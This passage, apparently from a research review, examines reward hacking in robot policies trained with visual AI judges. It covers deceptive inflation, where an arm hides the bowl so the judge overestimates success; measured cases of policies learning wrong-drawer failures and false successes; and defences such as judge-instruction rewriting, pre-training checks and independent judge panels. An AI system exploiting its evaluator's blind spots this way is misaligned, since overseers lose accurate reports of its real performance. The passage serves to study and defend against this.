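Training favours the policy with the best apparent performance. If that policy is truly worse than the best one available, it must cause more overestimation than the best one, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Their proof assumes that training finds the policy with the best apparent performance and that the same events always produce the same observation.

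In two made-up cases that show the difference, the arm can either stop over the bowl and hide it or retreat so the camera can see the result.

| What the judge believes about hidden bowls | Arm hides the bowl: true success rate | Arm hides the bowl: apparent rate | Arm retreats: true and apparent rate | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% contain the carrot | 50% | 80% | 70% | Hiding the bowl |
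| 60% contain the carrot | 90% | 60% | 75% | Retreating |

The upper row shows deceptive inflation. The judge overestimates success when it can't see the result, so training selects the worse behaviour and the success rate falls from a possible 70% to 50%. The lower row shows overjustification. The arm sometimes tips the bowl as it retreats to show the result, but the judge underestimates success so much when the bowl is hidden that training selects retreating anyway, which lowers the real success rate by 15 points.

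A stricter judge is therefore not necessarily safer. But the result doesn't show how large the loss will be, and there is no loss if the policy that looks best is also the best.

### Policies that exploited a visual reward

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how a visual reward changes a policy's mistakes. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained the same policy with different rewards and used the simulator's data to count how often the policy opened the wrong drawer.

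| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's own record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training with either visual reward increased successes, but it also increased wrong-drawer failures, which a laboratory tracking only the success rate would have missed. Training on the simulator's record increased only successes, so the visual rewards caused the extra failures.

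Robometer's accuracy gave no warning either. On the untrained policy's attempts, its AUROC was 0.85, but it was only 0.54 for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure is a weighted average. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all failures, and Robometer separated successes from the other 83% with an AUROC of about 0.91:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The other failures mostly made little progress, so they were easy to recognise and got low scores. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training led to fewer low-scoring attempts and more of both successes and wrong-drawer failures, as in the first version of the carrot example.

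The effect also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm, with 120 attempts for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

The images showed which drawer had opened, so Robometer's error was a misreading. It recognised the action but not which drawer the instruction meant. A hidden object should have the same effect if failures involving it receive high scores, but these experiments didn't test that.

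Training on a visual reward can also fail completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. A real robot trained with the same kind of judge to put a lid on a pot did learn something, but its success rate was about 20 points lower than with an improved judge.

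### When training on visual verdicts works

A flawed reward doesn't always lead to exploitation. Luo and colleagues also trained a simulated arm to stack a red cube on a block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. Before training, they used Robometer's scores to predict the effect of three arrangements. In one, stacks with the decoy scored higher than correct stacks, and training raised the decoy stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two, the decoy stacks disappeared and the success rate reached 88% and 84%. One of these two was the same as the bad arrangement except that the two cubes had swapped places.

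Visual verdicts can be a better reward than a simulator's success checker. On Lyu and colleagues' kitchen tasks, the checkers matched human judgments on only 69% of attempts, while PROVE-Lite, a small model the team trained to imitate PROVE's verdicts, matched them on 91%. Policies trained on PROVE-Lite's verdicts did 4.6 points better than those trained on the checkers' verdicts. Part of the gain came from giving failed attempts partial credit, such as for leaving a door slightly open instead of wide open. With only success-or-failure verdicts from PROVE-Lite, the gain was 2.6 points.

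Chen has built software that uses RoboJev's verdicts as rewards but hasn't measured how these rewards affect a policy. Chen warns that a policy could exploit errors in the verdicts.

### Defences

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced false successes by rewriting the judge's instruction before training. They cut a few successful demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, most of them before the task is complete. A second model sees examples the judge got wrong and proposes a new instruction, which the system keeps if the judge then does better on the clips. The score to maximise is

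TNR + 0.01 × TPR

so avoiding false successes counts a hundred times as much as recognising real ones. A judge that rejects everything scores 1.00, almost the perfect 1.01, so the team repeats the search ten times and takes the best result.

On a task in which the robot moves a can, the judge given the new instruction passed none of the unfinished clips, down from 26.1%, but recognised only 68.8% of real successes, down from 100%. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.84, yet the policy trained on the new verdicts did clearly better. For training, a judge that misses some successes can be more useful than one that passes failures, as long as it still rewards enough good attempts for the policy to learn from.

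The clips come only from successful demonstrations, so they show unfinished attempts but not other failures, such as an object that ends up behind its target. Some of the best instructions were factually wrong, including one that called a blue stick red, apparently because that matched the model's perception of the scene. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that such an instruction may stop working if visual conditions change.

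Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. The laboratory runs the untrained policy, has people or a simulator label the outcomes, and compares the judge's average score for each type of failure with its average for the attempts that this failure could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. However, it can't detect a type of failure that the untrained policy never produces.

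When the check flags a reward, training less only slows the growth of the errors, so the team instead changed the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, software puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position and renders the images again. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks as if nothing had happened and scores low. With this reward, the simulated policy succeeded in 31.3% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.0%, about the same as with the simulator's record. The method needs a simulator during training, and it wouldn't help with a carrot held above the bowl, because the instruction mentions the carrot.

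A laboratory could withhold the reward whenever the judge can't see the outcome. Stopping over the bowl would then earn no reward, so training would favour moving the arm away. But the policy may lose some real successes by moving the arm to show the result, as with the tipped bowl. Moving the camera instead would avoid those losses.

Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of judges that played no part in the training, and calculating

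share of the gain confirmed = gain according to the panel / gain according to the training judge

In the carrot example where both outcomes score the same, the success rate measured by the training judge rises from 30% to 93% in five rounds, a gain of 63 points. A panel that recognises every held carrot measures a rise from 20% to 62%, or 42 points, so it confirms two thirds of the gain. But if the panel consists of other models that receive the same images, it may also count held carrots as successes and confirm the whole gain. At least one panel member needs different evidence, such as images from a camera at the side of the bowl or a direct look inside it.
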